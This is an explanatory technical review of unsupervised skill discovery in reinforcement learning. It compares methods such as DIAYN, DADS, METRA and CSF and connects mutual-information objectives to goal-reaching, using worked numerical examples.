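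With DADS, the agent can choose skills without training a controller. Given a reward function, the planner samples candidate sequences of skills and simulates each one with q(s′|s,z). It then shifts its sampling towards the sequences that score well. The agent carries out the first skill in the resulting plan for a fixed number of steps, and then the planner plans again. In the hardest navigation setting, a plan had four skills of 25 steps each, so it covered 100 steps with only four choices.

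Sharma and colleagues sent the ant to goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. Planning over DADS's skills brought it closer to the goals than a leading method that planned over individual actions, even when that method had trained on the same goal. They also compared DADS with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to reach any goal it is given. That policy trained on goals within 10 metres along each axis, and its performance dropped suddenly beyond that range, while planning over skills got worse gradually. When the ant was rewarded only for arriving, the goal-conditioned policy failed, but planning over skills still worked well up to about 20 metres. DADS, too, used a model restricted to the ant's position in these comparisons, so its skills were already suited to navigation.

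The same paper reports that a learned controller could steer the ant with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills. This seems to conflict with DIAYN's own waypoint result, but DIAYN's waypoints were less than 3 metres from the start, and its controller held each skill for 100 steps instead of 10. Sharma and colleagues blame the variability of DIAYN's skills, since the same z could take the ant along very different paths. This is plausible because a skill that wanders randomly over its own region is ideal under DIAYN's objective, but a controller can't predict where in the region the ant will be.

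Most of this early work was limited to simulation because it needed so much data. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted DADS to learn from stored experience, which made it efficient enough to test on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

### Imitation

A trained discriminator can also find the skill that best matches a demonstration, even if the demonstration records only states and no actions:

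$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\prod_t q(z\mid s_t)$$

The agent then runs that skill, which can react to disturbances, unlike a replay of recorded actions. On the half-cheetah, DIAYN imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand.

In a larger test with 600 demonstrations, the full DIAYN method matched them more closely than versions with less action entropy, a learned prior, or only 5 skills instead of 50. The discriminator's confidence also predicted how close the match would be, so a user could reject a doubtful imitation before running it. However, the demonstrations came from other runs of DIAYN, so they showed the kinds of behaviour it tends to discover. Human demonstrations could be much harder to match.

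*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the demonstrations instead. It trains an encoder on 20 recorded human movements so that each movement gets its own direction in the space of z. It then freezes the encoder and uses DIAYN's reward with a movement's z to teach the policy to imitate that movement. Other values of z, combined with a copy of the encoder that keeps learning, produce variations. A simulated humanoid with 69 action variables learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch this way.

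*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that in methods like this, the useful behaviour comes from recorded motion, task rewards or competitive games, and mutual information has the modest role of organising that behaviour into skills a user can select. The original DIAYN experiments had no such guidance, except in the centre-of-mass version, and the agent could earn the full reward with small but detectable differences between skills.

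## Why do learned skills often cover little of the environment, and how is that corrected?

An agent trained to produce distinguishable skills often stays close to where it started. One reason is that mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell the skills apart, not on how far apart they take the agent. The other is that the discriminator has no training examples from places the agent has never visited, so it can't recognise the skill there and the agent gets little reward for going there.

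### Distance earns nothing

When DIAYN's discriminator is 90% sure which of four equally likely skills is active, complete certainty would add only 0.105 nats per step to the reward. The agent can gain this by moving each skill a few centimetres further from the others, and travelling further after that does not increase the reward.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, attribute poor coverage to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which defines mutual information. It depends on the probabilities of states but not on the distances between them, so stretching a map to ten times its size would not change the mutual information between skills and places on the map. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) concludes that mutual-information objectives tend to produce static skills. A robot with many joints can easily satisfy these objectives by standing still and holding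 a different pose for each skill.

### New states lose reward

Suppose four skills each cover a different part of a room, and the discriminator identifies each with 90% confidence. One skill then takes the robot through a door into a second room. The discriminator has no data from there, so at best it gives each skill a probability of 0.25, and the reward per step falls from 1.28 nats to zero. If the robot spends ten steps in the new room, it gets nearly 13 nats less than if it had stayed in the first.

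With N skills, the reward can reach log N in a familiar state but is zero in a state that no skill has visited. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) derived this in *Explore, Discover and Learn* for both the reverse form of mutual information, which DIAYN uses, and the forward form, which DADS uses. They also ran one algorithm of each kind in a maze with narrow passages. Neither reached more of the maze than an untrained policy with random weights. The algorithms only sorted the random policy's behaviour into skills and reinforced it.

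Their reverse-form algorithm left out DIAYN's bonus for random actions, and that bonus might have helped. However, in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran DIAYN and DADS in another maze for 250,000 steps, and neither reached the far side.

The two causes need different remedies. Better exploration lets the agent find distant states, but a mutual information objective doesn't reward using them if nearby states already identify the skills. An objective that rewards distance still needs a training signal that extends beyond familiar states.

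### Exploring first

Campos and colleagues kept the mutual information objective and changed how they optimised it. Their method, EDL, has three separate stages:

1. Collect a set of states that the skills should eventually cover. These can come from a policy trained to visit states evenly, from existing data, or from an oracle that supplies valid states.

2. Train a variational autoencoder on those states. This is a pair of networks, of which one compresses a state into a code z and the other, the decoder, models which states belong to each code.

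3. Train the policy to visit the states that the decoder associates with its z, using the reward

$$r(s,z)=\ln q(s\mid z)$$

The decoder no longer changes in the third stage, so the reward doesn't depend on where the robot has been. Suppose the decoder models one skill's states as a bell curve centred on a point, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Apart from a constant, the reward is −50 when the robot is 10 metres from the point and −12.5 when it is 5 metres away. The reward therefore rises as the robot approaches the point, even if it has never been there.

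EDL's skills covered the maze much better. The set of states also lets the designer influence what the agent learns, because leaving out part of the maze removes the incentive to go there. But the first stage must find these states, which may be the hardest part of the problem in a large environment. Without an oracle or existing data, an agent still needs another reward for exploring.

### Bonuses for exploring

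Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, add a bonus that offsets the discriminator's lack of data. A discriminator can be unsure because two skills really do visit the same state, or because it has seen too few examples. Only the second kind of uncertainty is a reason to explore. To separate them, the researchers train several discriminators and reward the agent for visiting states where they disagree. The method is called DISDAIN, short for "discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward", and its bonus is an information gain:

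$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s)=H\Big[\tfrac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i(z\mid s)\Big]-\tfrac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}H\big[q_i(z\mid s)\big]$$

Here H is the entropy over skills and K is the number of discriminators. Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator assigns probability 1 to the first skill, and the other assigns probability 1 to the second. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with 1 bit of entropy, so the bonus is 1 bit. In a familiar state that both skills visit equally often, both discriminators predict an even split. Each prediction and their average then have 1 bit of entropy, so the bonus is zero.

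DISDAIN's bonus fades as the discriminators train on more data and come to agree. The method improved skill learning in a four-room grid and across 57 Atari games played from the screen image. But it addresses only the discriminators' lack of data. Once the discriminators agree, the reward again doesn't favor distant states over nearby ones.

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent directly for spreading out. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, use the forward form of mutual information, which has a separate term for the entropy of the agent's behaviour. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) gives the entropy estimate as a sum of logarithms of distances:

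$$H_{\text{particle}}\;\propto\;\sum_i \ln\lVert h_i-h_i^{*}\rVert$$

Each h is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a pair of consecutive states, and h* is one of its nearest neighbours among the other embeddings. The reward is high when the agent does something unlike the rest of the batch. Each doubling of an embedding's distance to its neighbours adds ln 2 (0.69 nats) to the reward, with no upper limit. A contrastive loss, similar to the InfoNCE loss used to estimate empowerment, trains the network so that the embeddings also reflect which skill was running.

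Laskin and colleagues tested CIC on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. On this benchmark, the agent first trains for a long time without a task reward, then has a short time to adapt to each task using that task's reward. CIC adapted 1.79 times as efficiently as earlier skill-learning methods and 1.18 times as efficiently as the next best exploration method.

The benchmark measures how well a pre-trained agent adapts, not how much of the environment its skills cover. When Park and colleagues measured coverage in a different set of environments, CIC failed to explore large parts of them. An entropy bonus rewards all unfamiliar behaviour equally, so a robot with many joints can keep finding unfamiliar poses without walking anywhere.

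*Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) aims to balance spreading skills out with keeping them recognisable by splitting each skill into two parts. In the first part, the agent travels reliably to a particular region, and in the second it wanders around that region. The agent chains the first parts into a growing tree, so new skills can start from the places that earlier ones reach.

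Xiao and colleagues instead estimate how often each skill visits each state and push the skills towards different regions, using the reward

$$r(s,z)=\ln\frac{\lambda\,d_z(s)}{\lambda\,d_z(s)\,p(z)+\sum_{z'\ne z}d_{z'}(s)\,p(z')}$$

Here d_z(s) is how densely skill z visits state s. If λ is 1, the average of this reward is the ordinary mutual information. A larger λ weakens the incentive to remove other skills from a state the current skill already visits. A second reward, similar to a bonus for rarely visited states, makes each skill explore further. The skills spread until they overlap, then separate, and then spread again.

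### Rewarding distance

Instead of adding a bonus to mutual information, *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* replaces it with an objective that counts distance. The method, LSD, learns a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and gives each skill a direction z in the same space. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, write its reward and its constraint as

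$$r=(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top}z,\qquad \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert\le\lVert s'-s\rVert$$

The reward is the distance the agent moves in direction z between the first state and the last, measured in the space of φ. The constraint prevents φ from placing two states further apart than they really are, so φ can't magnify a tiny movement into an enormous one, and the agent has to travel to earn a large reward. If φ gives the robot's position on the floor and z points east, walking 10 metres east earns 10 and walking 1 metre east earns 1.

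The constraint uses the straight-line distance between states, which makes sense for lists of positions but little sense for camera images. A change in lighting can alter every pixel, while a long walk across a plain floor alters almost none. In Park and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with LSD learned to move around when given positions and joint angles, but not when given images.

### METRA's objective, step by step

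METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This temporal distance doesn't depend on whether the agent receives coordinates or pixels.

Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over pairs of a state and a skill. One contains the pairs that really occur, p(s,z). The other draws the state and the skill separately, p(s)p(z). Park and colleagues replace the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around. Moving the same probability twice as far takes twice the effort, so this quantity depends on distance. They then simplify it until an agent can optimise it:

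1. A standard theorem turns the Wasserstein distance into a search for a scoring function f that gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,f(s,z)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\,f(s,z)\Big)$$

The condition under "sup" means that two pairs a distance of 3 apart can differ in score by at most 3. Without it, multiplying f by a thousand would multiply the result by a thousand.

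2. The score takes the form φ(s)ᵀψ(z), with a separate limit on how fast φ and ψ can change. These limits are not quite equivalent to the limit on f, but they are easier to enforce.

3. The objective considers only the final state of each run, and ψ(z) is simply z. If the skills average to zero, the term for shuffled pairs disappears and leaves the average of φ(s_T)ᵀz. The starting state doesn't depend on the skill, so we can subtract φ(s₀)ᵀz without changing the average.

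4. The total change from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T) is the sum of the changes at every step, so the agent can receive its reward one step at a time:

$$r(s,z,s')=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

5. The limit on φ now has to use temporal distance, which nobody knows in advance. But it's enough to require that states one step apart are at most 1 apart under φ. A journey of n steps can then cover a distance of at most n.

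The full problem is

$$\sup_{\pi,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^{\top}z\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert_2\le 1\ \text{ for all adjacent } s,s'$$

In a long corridor, let φ number the squares from left to right, and let z be either +1 or −1. When z is +1, a robot that moves 50 squares to the right earns 50, while one that moves one square to the right and stops earns 1, even though a discriminator could tell either skill from its mirror image equally well. Moving back and forth earns nothing, because the rewards for steps right (+1) and left (−1) cancel.

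During training, the agent collects episodes with random skills and updates φ and a multiplier λ that sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. It then trains the policy on the reward with SAC, which DIAYN also uses.

The number of dimensions of φ also matters. A simulated ant's state has 29 dimensions, but φ had only two in the experiments. The reward is largest when those two encode whatever takes the most steps to change. Crossing the floor takes far longer than moving a leg, so φ tends to encode the ant's position, and the ant learns to run in different directions. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most, and prove that the two are equivalent in a simplified case.

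### What METRA achieved

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, three of which gave the agent only 64 × 64 colour images. METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from images, which the researchers believe no unsupervised method had done before. When a controller learned to choose among the trained skills, METRA's were best or close to best on all five tasks.

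Methods that only seek unfamiliar states didn't fully explore even the ant's environment, where the agent received joint angles and positions instead of images. Park and colleagues explain that the ant's joint angles have practically endless combinations, so an agent can keep finding new ones without covering much of the floor.

The measure of coverage suits METRA in four of the environments, because it is how much of the floor or track the robot crossed, and temporal distance favours that kind of behaviour. The floors in the image-based walking environments were also coloured so that the agent could work out where it was. In the fifth environment, a kitchen, coverage was the number of tasks completed, and the methods that seek unfamiliar states also did reasonably well.

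METRA's distance under φ is the same in both directions, but travel time may not be. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 30 to climb back, the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart under φ, so METRA rewards the robot little for the climb. The reward also favours movement in a straight line under φ, which may rule out some behaviours. Park and colleagues did not test METRA on other types of environment, such as Atari games.

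### Does METRA abandon mutual information?

Park and colleagues present METRA as a replacement for mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information skill learning can explain most of its success. They start from a contrastive lower bound on the information that a transition from s to s′ carries about the skill:

$$I(S,S';Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z'}\Big]$$

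The first term is what METRA maximises. The second compares the same movement with randomly drawn skills z′, and it grows with the length of the movement. For short movements it is roughly the squared length divided by 2d, where d is the number of dimensions of φ. METRA's constraint also penalises squared length, so both objectives should train φ in similar ways. The approximation is good at the lengths that matter. For example, it gives 0.25 for a movement of length 1 in two dimensions, where the exact value is 0.236. However, the two penalties match only at one particular value of the multiplier λ, which METRA adjusts during training.

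In an experiment with the ant, Zheng and colleagues trained φ with the contrastive bound instead of METRA's constrained objective and left the rest of METRA unchanged. The ant covered as much ground as before. This is strong evidence that the Wasserstein derivation isn't necessary for training φ, at least for the ant.

They also argue that METRA doesn't enforce its own constraint. The constraint should apply to every pair of adjacent states, but METRA uses a single multiplier for all pairs, so they conclude that it limits only the average squared length. After training on the ant for 20 million steps, they measured an average of 0.9884, with individual values spread around it.

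In this argument, Zheng and colleagues ignore METRA's cap on how much a pair under the limit can offset pairs over it, because the cap is only 0.001. But a cap that small has a large effect, because it stops many short movements from making up for a few long ones. Once λ has settled, the average excess over the limit can't be more than 0.001. METRA's actual rule is therefore closer to a constraint on every pair than their version is, and an average of 0.9884 is compatible with both rules.

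The policy is where METRA departs most clearly from mutual information. Its reward uses only the first term of the bound. Zheng and colleagues show that this is approximately a lower bound on a different quantity:

$$I(S,S';Z)-I\big(S,S';\,\phi(S')-\phi(S)\big)$$

This is a form of the information bottleneck, which favours a representation that keeps information about the skill and discards other details of the transition. The ant failed to discover skills when the second term was put back into the reward, so that the policy maximised the full mutual information bound. That term penalises every movement, whatever its direction. In two dimensions, the penalty is 0.236 for a movement of length 1 and 0.824 for one of length 2, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to move in the direction of z can lose reward by moving.

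The form of the score mattered just as much. Zheng and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring a transition against a skill. All three validly bound mutual information, but they severely hurt performance.

Zheng and colleagues are right that a designer can start from mutual information and arrive at a method like METRA. But their experiments also support Park and colleagues' practical complaint, because maximising the bound directly did not work. The agent spread out only when its reward was based on movement under φ and had no term penalising long movements. Mutual information alone doesn't imply either choice.

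A simplified method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ with the contrastive bound, giving the second term five times its usual weight, and trains the policy on METRA's reward. Because that reward is a movement multiplied by z, CSF can predict the movement separately. A network ψ(s,a,z) estimates the total discounted movement that will follow an action. These estimates are called successor features, and the policy chooses actions that make ψ(s,a,z)ᵀz large.

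Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA, CIC, DIAYN, DADS and another mutual information method on six tasks, using ten random seeds. CSF covered as much ground as METRA on the half-cheetah and the humanoid. They also tested whether the agents could reach goals without further training, by setting z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(goal). All the methods did about equally well on the half-cheetah, but METRA and CSF did best on the humanoid, with METRA slightly ahead. METRA and CSF also performed similarly when a controller chose the skills. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether CSF would work in environments with many objects, hidden information or more randomness.

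### Steering towards useful behaviour

A skill set can cover much of the environment and still contain few behaviors that people want. Rho and colleagues trained METRA on a humanoid with 359 observation variables, and its arms, legs, torso and head learned to move independently and arbitrarily. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, but only a small fraction of them look like walking or punching. Their own method learns from recorded human movements, which show which movements belong together. However, someone has to choose the recordings, and the resulting skills are mostly variations on them.

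Language can also supply this information. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, describe an earlier method, LGSD, that replaces temporal distance with a language-based distance so that the skills differ in meaning. Rho and colleagues say that such guidance is too high-level for a body with as many joints as the one they use.

Chang and colleagues use the symmetry of the environment. An ant that has learned to walk north on an open floor shouldn't need to learn separately how to walk east, because it can rotate the same behaviour. Their method builds this symmetry into the state representation φ and the policy, so that rotating the skill vector z rotates the path. They prove that this constraint doesn't lower the best achievable value of the Wasserstein objective if rotation leaves the dynamics, the starting states, the distribution of skills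 and the measure of distance unchanged, because at least one optimal solution then has the same symmetry. They report broader coverage and faster learning of later tasks than a strong distance-based method. The symmetry assumption is demanding, though, since a slope or a wall on one side of the floor would break it.

Human feedback requires less knowledge in advance. In Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, a person watches short clips of the agent during training and labels each one bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). To rate a new state, the method measures its distance under φ to the nearest state with each label, and averages the three labels with more weight on the closer ones. The resulting number, w(s), multiplies METRA's reward:

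$$r=w(s)\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

Suppose a state is at distance 0 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one. Its w is then 1.80. If we swap the distances to the good and bad examples, w falls to 0.20, so the same movement earns about nine times as much in the good region as in the bad one.

No extra model has to be trained on the labels, which helps when there are few of them. The method works because φ places states close together if the agent can move quickly between them, and such states are usually about equally desirable. This assumption is weakest at the edge of a hazard, where a single step can take a robot from safety into danger. Luan and colleagues report that the skills avoided hazards and performed nearly as well on later tasks as skills learned with perfect guidance. But w is never negative, so a skill only earns less reward in a bad region, and it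 could still cross one if the route beyond earned enough.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* has people label each behaviour by type, such as "running" or "kicking the ball", or as irrelevant. The method sets aside an equal share of the skills for each type, so the agent can't concentrate on whichever is easiest. The paper argues that labels scale better than the more common approach of asking people which of two clips they prefer. Its proof assumes that the questioner picks one type of behaviour and then asks for a preference within it. Under that assumption, the chance that a preference gives useful information about a relevant type shrinks in proportion to the number of types, while the chance for a label stays constant. The experiments used simulated feedback, so they do not show how well the method works when people are unsure or disagree about a label,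 such as whether a behaviour is jogging or running.

### Changing one thing at a time

Colaço Carr and colleagues use knowledge about how the state divides into variables, such as the positions of the robot, a wrench and a hammer. Ordinary skills only have to end in different states, so a skill that fetches the hammer may also drop the wrench. The researchers train focused skills, each of which should change one or more target variables and leave the rest alone. They measure a skill's side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between its start and its end. If a robot fetching a cup always leaves a door open and knocks over a vase in one run out of five, the skill's side effects are 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

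The reward for a focused skill adds up an ordinary skill reward for each target variable and subtracts a penalty ℓ for changes to the others:

$$r_{\text{focused}}=\sum_{i\in\mathcal V}r_i-\ell(\text{other variables})$$

The ordinary reward can come from Variational Intrinsic Control, DIAYN or LSD, applied to one variable at a time.

Focusing skills also improves coverage, because focused skills combine well. On a panel with three switches, three skills that each flip one switch can produce all eight settings when used in sequence, while three skills that each set the whole panel to a fixed pattern can produce only three, however many times the agent uses them. Colaço Carr and colleagues measured the fraction of final states that an agent could reach by chaining skills. Focusing tripled this fraction across the three base methods.

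An earlier method, DUSDi, tries to limit side effects by minimising the mutual information between a skill and the variables it isn't meant to control. This can fail when every skill has the same side effect. If every skill knocks over a vase, its state can't be used to tell which skill was running, so the mutual information is zero and DUSDi doesn't penalise the damage. A direct penalty counts the change whether or not it identifies the skill. On two tasks where side effects mattered, focused skills learned faster than DUSDi's and ended with better performance.

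The goal in those tasks mentioned only some of the variables, and the focused skills mostly left the others unchanged without explicit instruction. However, the method needs a designer to supply the list of variables, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. The basic definition also counts every changed variable equally, so moving a chair is as bad as breaking a vase unless the designer chooses a penalty that treats them differently.

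## Does learning diverse skills help an agent reach goals?

Zheng and colleagues could send an agent to a goal without further training by choosing the skill whose direction pointed toward that goal. Skills trained with mutual information only have to be distinguishable, so it isn't obvious why they should be good for reaching goals. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains for this directly, by rewarding a policy π(a|s,g) for reaching the goal g it is given.

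### When every skill is a goal

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two kinds of training coincide in a special case. Let z be a state that the agent should reach, and replace the learned discriminator with a fixed bell curve centred on the agent's current state, with standard deviation σ. If all goals are equally likely, the skill reward becomes

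$$\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)=-\frac{\lVert s-z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

This is an ordinary goal-reaching reward, which rises as the agent approaches z. The variational lower bound on mutual information holds for any discriminator, including a fixed one, so an agent that learns to reach goals with this reward also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between goals and states.

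A fixed discriminator avoids one cause of poor coverage, because the reward still points towards the goal in a room that the agent has never entered. But the bound can be very loose, and someone has to choose how to measure distance. By default, every coordinate counts equally, including any that the agent can't control.

Choi and colleagues tested a small correction in which the agent learns a separate σ for each coordinate. Shrinking σ raises the reward where the agent reliably gets close to its goal and lowers it where the agent keeps missing. In a simulation of a point moving in two dimensions, with random gusts along one, σ settled at 0.368 in the calm direction and 1.648 in the windy one. Under the formula above, an error in the calm direction counts about 20 times as much as an error in the windy one. With ten dimensions, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm direction sooner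 than an agent with a fixed σ.

A more flexible discriminator isn't always better. On a similar task with 20 skills, a neural network discriminator was 91% accurate, but the regions it assigned to the skills had jagged edges, which guide the policy poorly. Limiting how quickly the network's output could change with its input smoothed the edges and raised accuracy to 96%. With 50 skills, the same limit lowered accuracy from 83% to 78%.

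The equivalence assumes that each skill stands for one state, which greatly limits where it applies. DIAYN's skills have no assigned targets, and there are usually far fewer skills than states. The equivalence therefore doesn't explain why skills learned without targets should help an agent reach a given target.

### Three meanings of reaching a goal

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, drop the one-to-one assumption. They begin with a complication, which is that researchers score goal-reaching in at least three ways:

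- With a persistent goal, the agent earns 1 − γ every time it is at the goal, with later rewards discounted. Its expected score is the discounted occupancy of the goal, counted from the first move.
- With exact timing, the agent earns 1 if it is at the goal at step K, and nothing otherwise. Its expected score is the probability of being there at that step.
- With an opportunity window, the agent earns a reward the first time it reaches the goal, provided this happens within K steps. Arriving at step T earns γ to the power T − 1.

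These can demand different behaviour in the same world. In the example that Modirshanechi and colleagues use, an agent has to cross a river. It can jump at once, with an 8% chance of success, or walk to a bridge and cross safely, which takes three steps. Suppose it could also walk one step towards the bridge and jump from there with a 10% chance, that a failed jump ends the attempt, and that the agent stays on the far bank once it arrives. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expected scores are:

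| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Take the bridge | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Each scoring method has a different best plan. The bridge takes too long for a two-step deadline but is best if the agent has unlimited time. Under exact timing, the agent gains nothing extra by arriving early, so it should take the extra step and jump from the better spot.

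Algorithms often have one of these meanings built in. Hindsight experience replay, a common training method, takes an episode in which the agent missed its goal and relabels it as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended up. Its simplest form uses the final state of a fixed-length episode as the new goal, which suits goals that must be reached at an exact time. Contrastive methods that estimate occupancy suit persistent goals.

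The conflict disappears in some common settings. If nothing is random, taking the shortest path is optimal for both a persistent goal and a window of any length. If the window has no end, the best stationary policies, whose choices don't depend on the time, are the same as for a persistent goal. If the agent can wait anywhere and the window has no discount, it can arrive as early as possible and stay there, which is also optimal for exact timing. Some standard benchmarks are deterministic, so the choice of scoring may matter less there than on a robot whose actions sometimes fail.

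### Goal sensitivity

Under all three meanings, a good agent's behaviour has to depend on the goal it receives. Let J(s,g,π_g) be the expected score for goal g when the agent starts in s and pursues g, and let J(s,g,π_g′) be its score for g when it is really pursuing g′. Modirshanechi and colleagues define goal sensitivity as the average difference over all pairs of the N possible goals:

$$\mathcal C(s,\pi)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g,g'}\Big(J(s,g,\pi_g)-J(s,g,\pi_{g'})\Big)$$

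It measures how much better the agent does at a goal g when given that goal than when given a random one. A policy is called consistent if no difference in the sum is negative, so that pursuing another goal is never a better way to reach g than pursuing g.

For persistent goals and exact timing, sensitivity determines performance completely. If J(s,π) is the agent's average score over all goals, then

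$$J(s,\pi)=\mathcal C(s,\pi)+\frac1N$$

An agent can be in only one state when it is scored. Whatever goal it is pursuing, its chances of being in each of the N states add up to 1, so its average score on a randomly chosen goal is 1/N. Sensitivity is the agent's success rate minus this constant, so a policy that maximises sensitivity also maximises performance. With ten states and 90% success, for example, sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

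In a deterministic world, the highest achievable sensitivity under exact timing also gives the original form of empowerment:

$$\mathfrak E_K(s)=\log\big(1+N\,\mathcal C^*(s)\big)$$

On the nine-square grid, a robot that can move or stay put at each step can reach six squares in two steps from a corner. The best possible performance is 6/9, so the highest sensitivity is 5/9. The formula then gives log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which equals the logarithm of the number of reachable squares.

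The equality fails for opportunity windows, because an agent can pass through several goals in one run. Suppose there are four goals, A, B, C and D. The agent can reach A, C and D with certainty and without passing through another goal. One route to B always works but passes through A. A direct route reaches B 90% of the time and otherwise ends at C. With no discount, the certain route gives perfect performance but a sensitivity of only 0.688, because the agent also scores on A when pursuing B. The direct route lowers average performance to 0.975 and raises sensitivity to 0.725.

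Maximising sensitivity would therefore lead to a slightly worse policy. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the loss in the window case is at most 1 − N𝒞\*/(N − 1), where 𝒞\* is the highest achievable sensitivity. In this example, this bound is 0.033 and the actual loss is 0.025.

### From success to information

Skill learning maximises information instead of sensitivity, so the next step is to connect the two. Suppose an observer sees only where the agent is at step K and has to guess which goal it was pursuing. For N equally likely goals and a success rate x, the information I that the final state gives about the goal satisfies

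$$I\;\ge\;\ln N-h(x)-(1-x)\ln(N-1)$$

where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain an observer can be if a guess is usually right. Here the observer simply guesses that the agent has reached its goal. There is also an upper bound for consistent policies, which for success rates of at least one half is

$$I\;\le\;\ln N-2(1-x)\ln 2$$

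With ten states and 90% success, the mutual information between the goal and the final state is between 1.76 and 2.16 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. It is 1.76 nats if the agent reaches every goal 90% of the time and its misses are spread evenly over the other nine states. It is 2.16 nats if the agent always reaches nine of the goals but goes to the ninth when the goal is the tenth. The second agent has higher mutual information with the same average success, even though it never reaches one of its goals.

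The mutual information between an agent's goal and its final state also bounds its success rate, and this is the direction that matters for pre-training. If a consistent agent has 2 nats of this information, its success rate must be between about 78% and 95%. More information doesn't always mean better performance, but enough of it guarantees a minimum success rate.

That guarantee depends on consistency. An agent that always goes to the wrong place according to a fixed rule conveys the full 2.30 nats but never succeeds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* raises this relabelling problem for human goals. For skills, Modirshanechi and colleagues solve it by using whichever skill scores best on each goal from each starting state. The resulting policy is always consistent. Finding the best skill still takes experience or a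 good predictor, and the mutual information objective supplies neither.

### Which skills suit which task?

Once a fixed rule assigns a skill to every goal, the goal affects behaviour only through the skill. The goal and the outcome therefore share exactly as much information as the skill and the outcome do, provided that both measurements use the same mix of skills. This connects goal-reaching to the quantity that skill learning maximises. Each task has its own matching objective, which depends on what the skills need to differ in:

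| Goal task | What should identify the skill | General bounds on information from sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | State at a random stopping time | Lower and upper |
| Exact timing | State at step K | Lower and upper |
| Opportunity window | Discounted first visits to all states | Lower only |

Variational Intrinsic Control identifies options by their final states, so with fixed-length episodes it suits goals that must be reached at an exact time. The occupancy measure that Ji and colleagues use suits persistent goals, except that it also counts the starting state. For goals that must be reached within a time window, Modirshanechi and colleagues had to define a new variable, a list with one entry per state. A state's entry is γ^(T − 1) if the agent first visits it at step T within the window, and zero otherwise.

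In the window case, they prove only that this list and the goal share at least 2𝒞² nats. A sensitivity of 0.5, for example, implies at least 0.5 nats. There is no general bound in the other direction because the list can reveal the goal in ways that hardly affect the score. Suppose a robot waits in its room for 100 steps and then visits nine other rooms, starting with the one it was sent to. If the goal is its own room, it never leaves. The order of first visits then identifies the goal perfectly, giving the maximum of 2.30 nats. Even though this policy is consistent, the robot scores almost nothing on nine of its ten goals, because with γ = 0.9 a reward that late is worth less than 0.00003.

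Modirshanechi and colleagues prove an upper bound under three further assumptions, one of which limits how much visits to other states can reveal. They leave open which skill objective is best for the window case. Where a window and a persistent goal have the same optimal policy, as in a deterministic world, training for the persistent goal partly avoids the problem.

### Different paths, same destination

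When skills are identified by their whole path, they can differ in ways that don't matter for the task. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a set of skills that follow different paths but all end in the same state. The path identifies each skill perfectly, so the training objective is at its maximum, but the skills are useless for reaching goals at an exact time.

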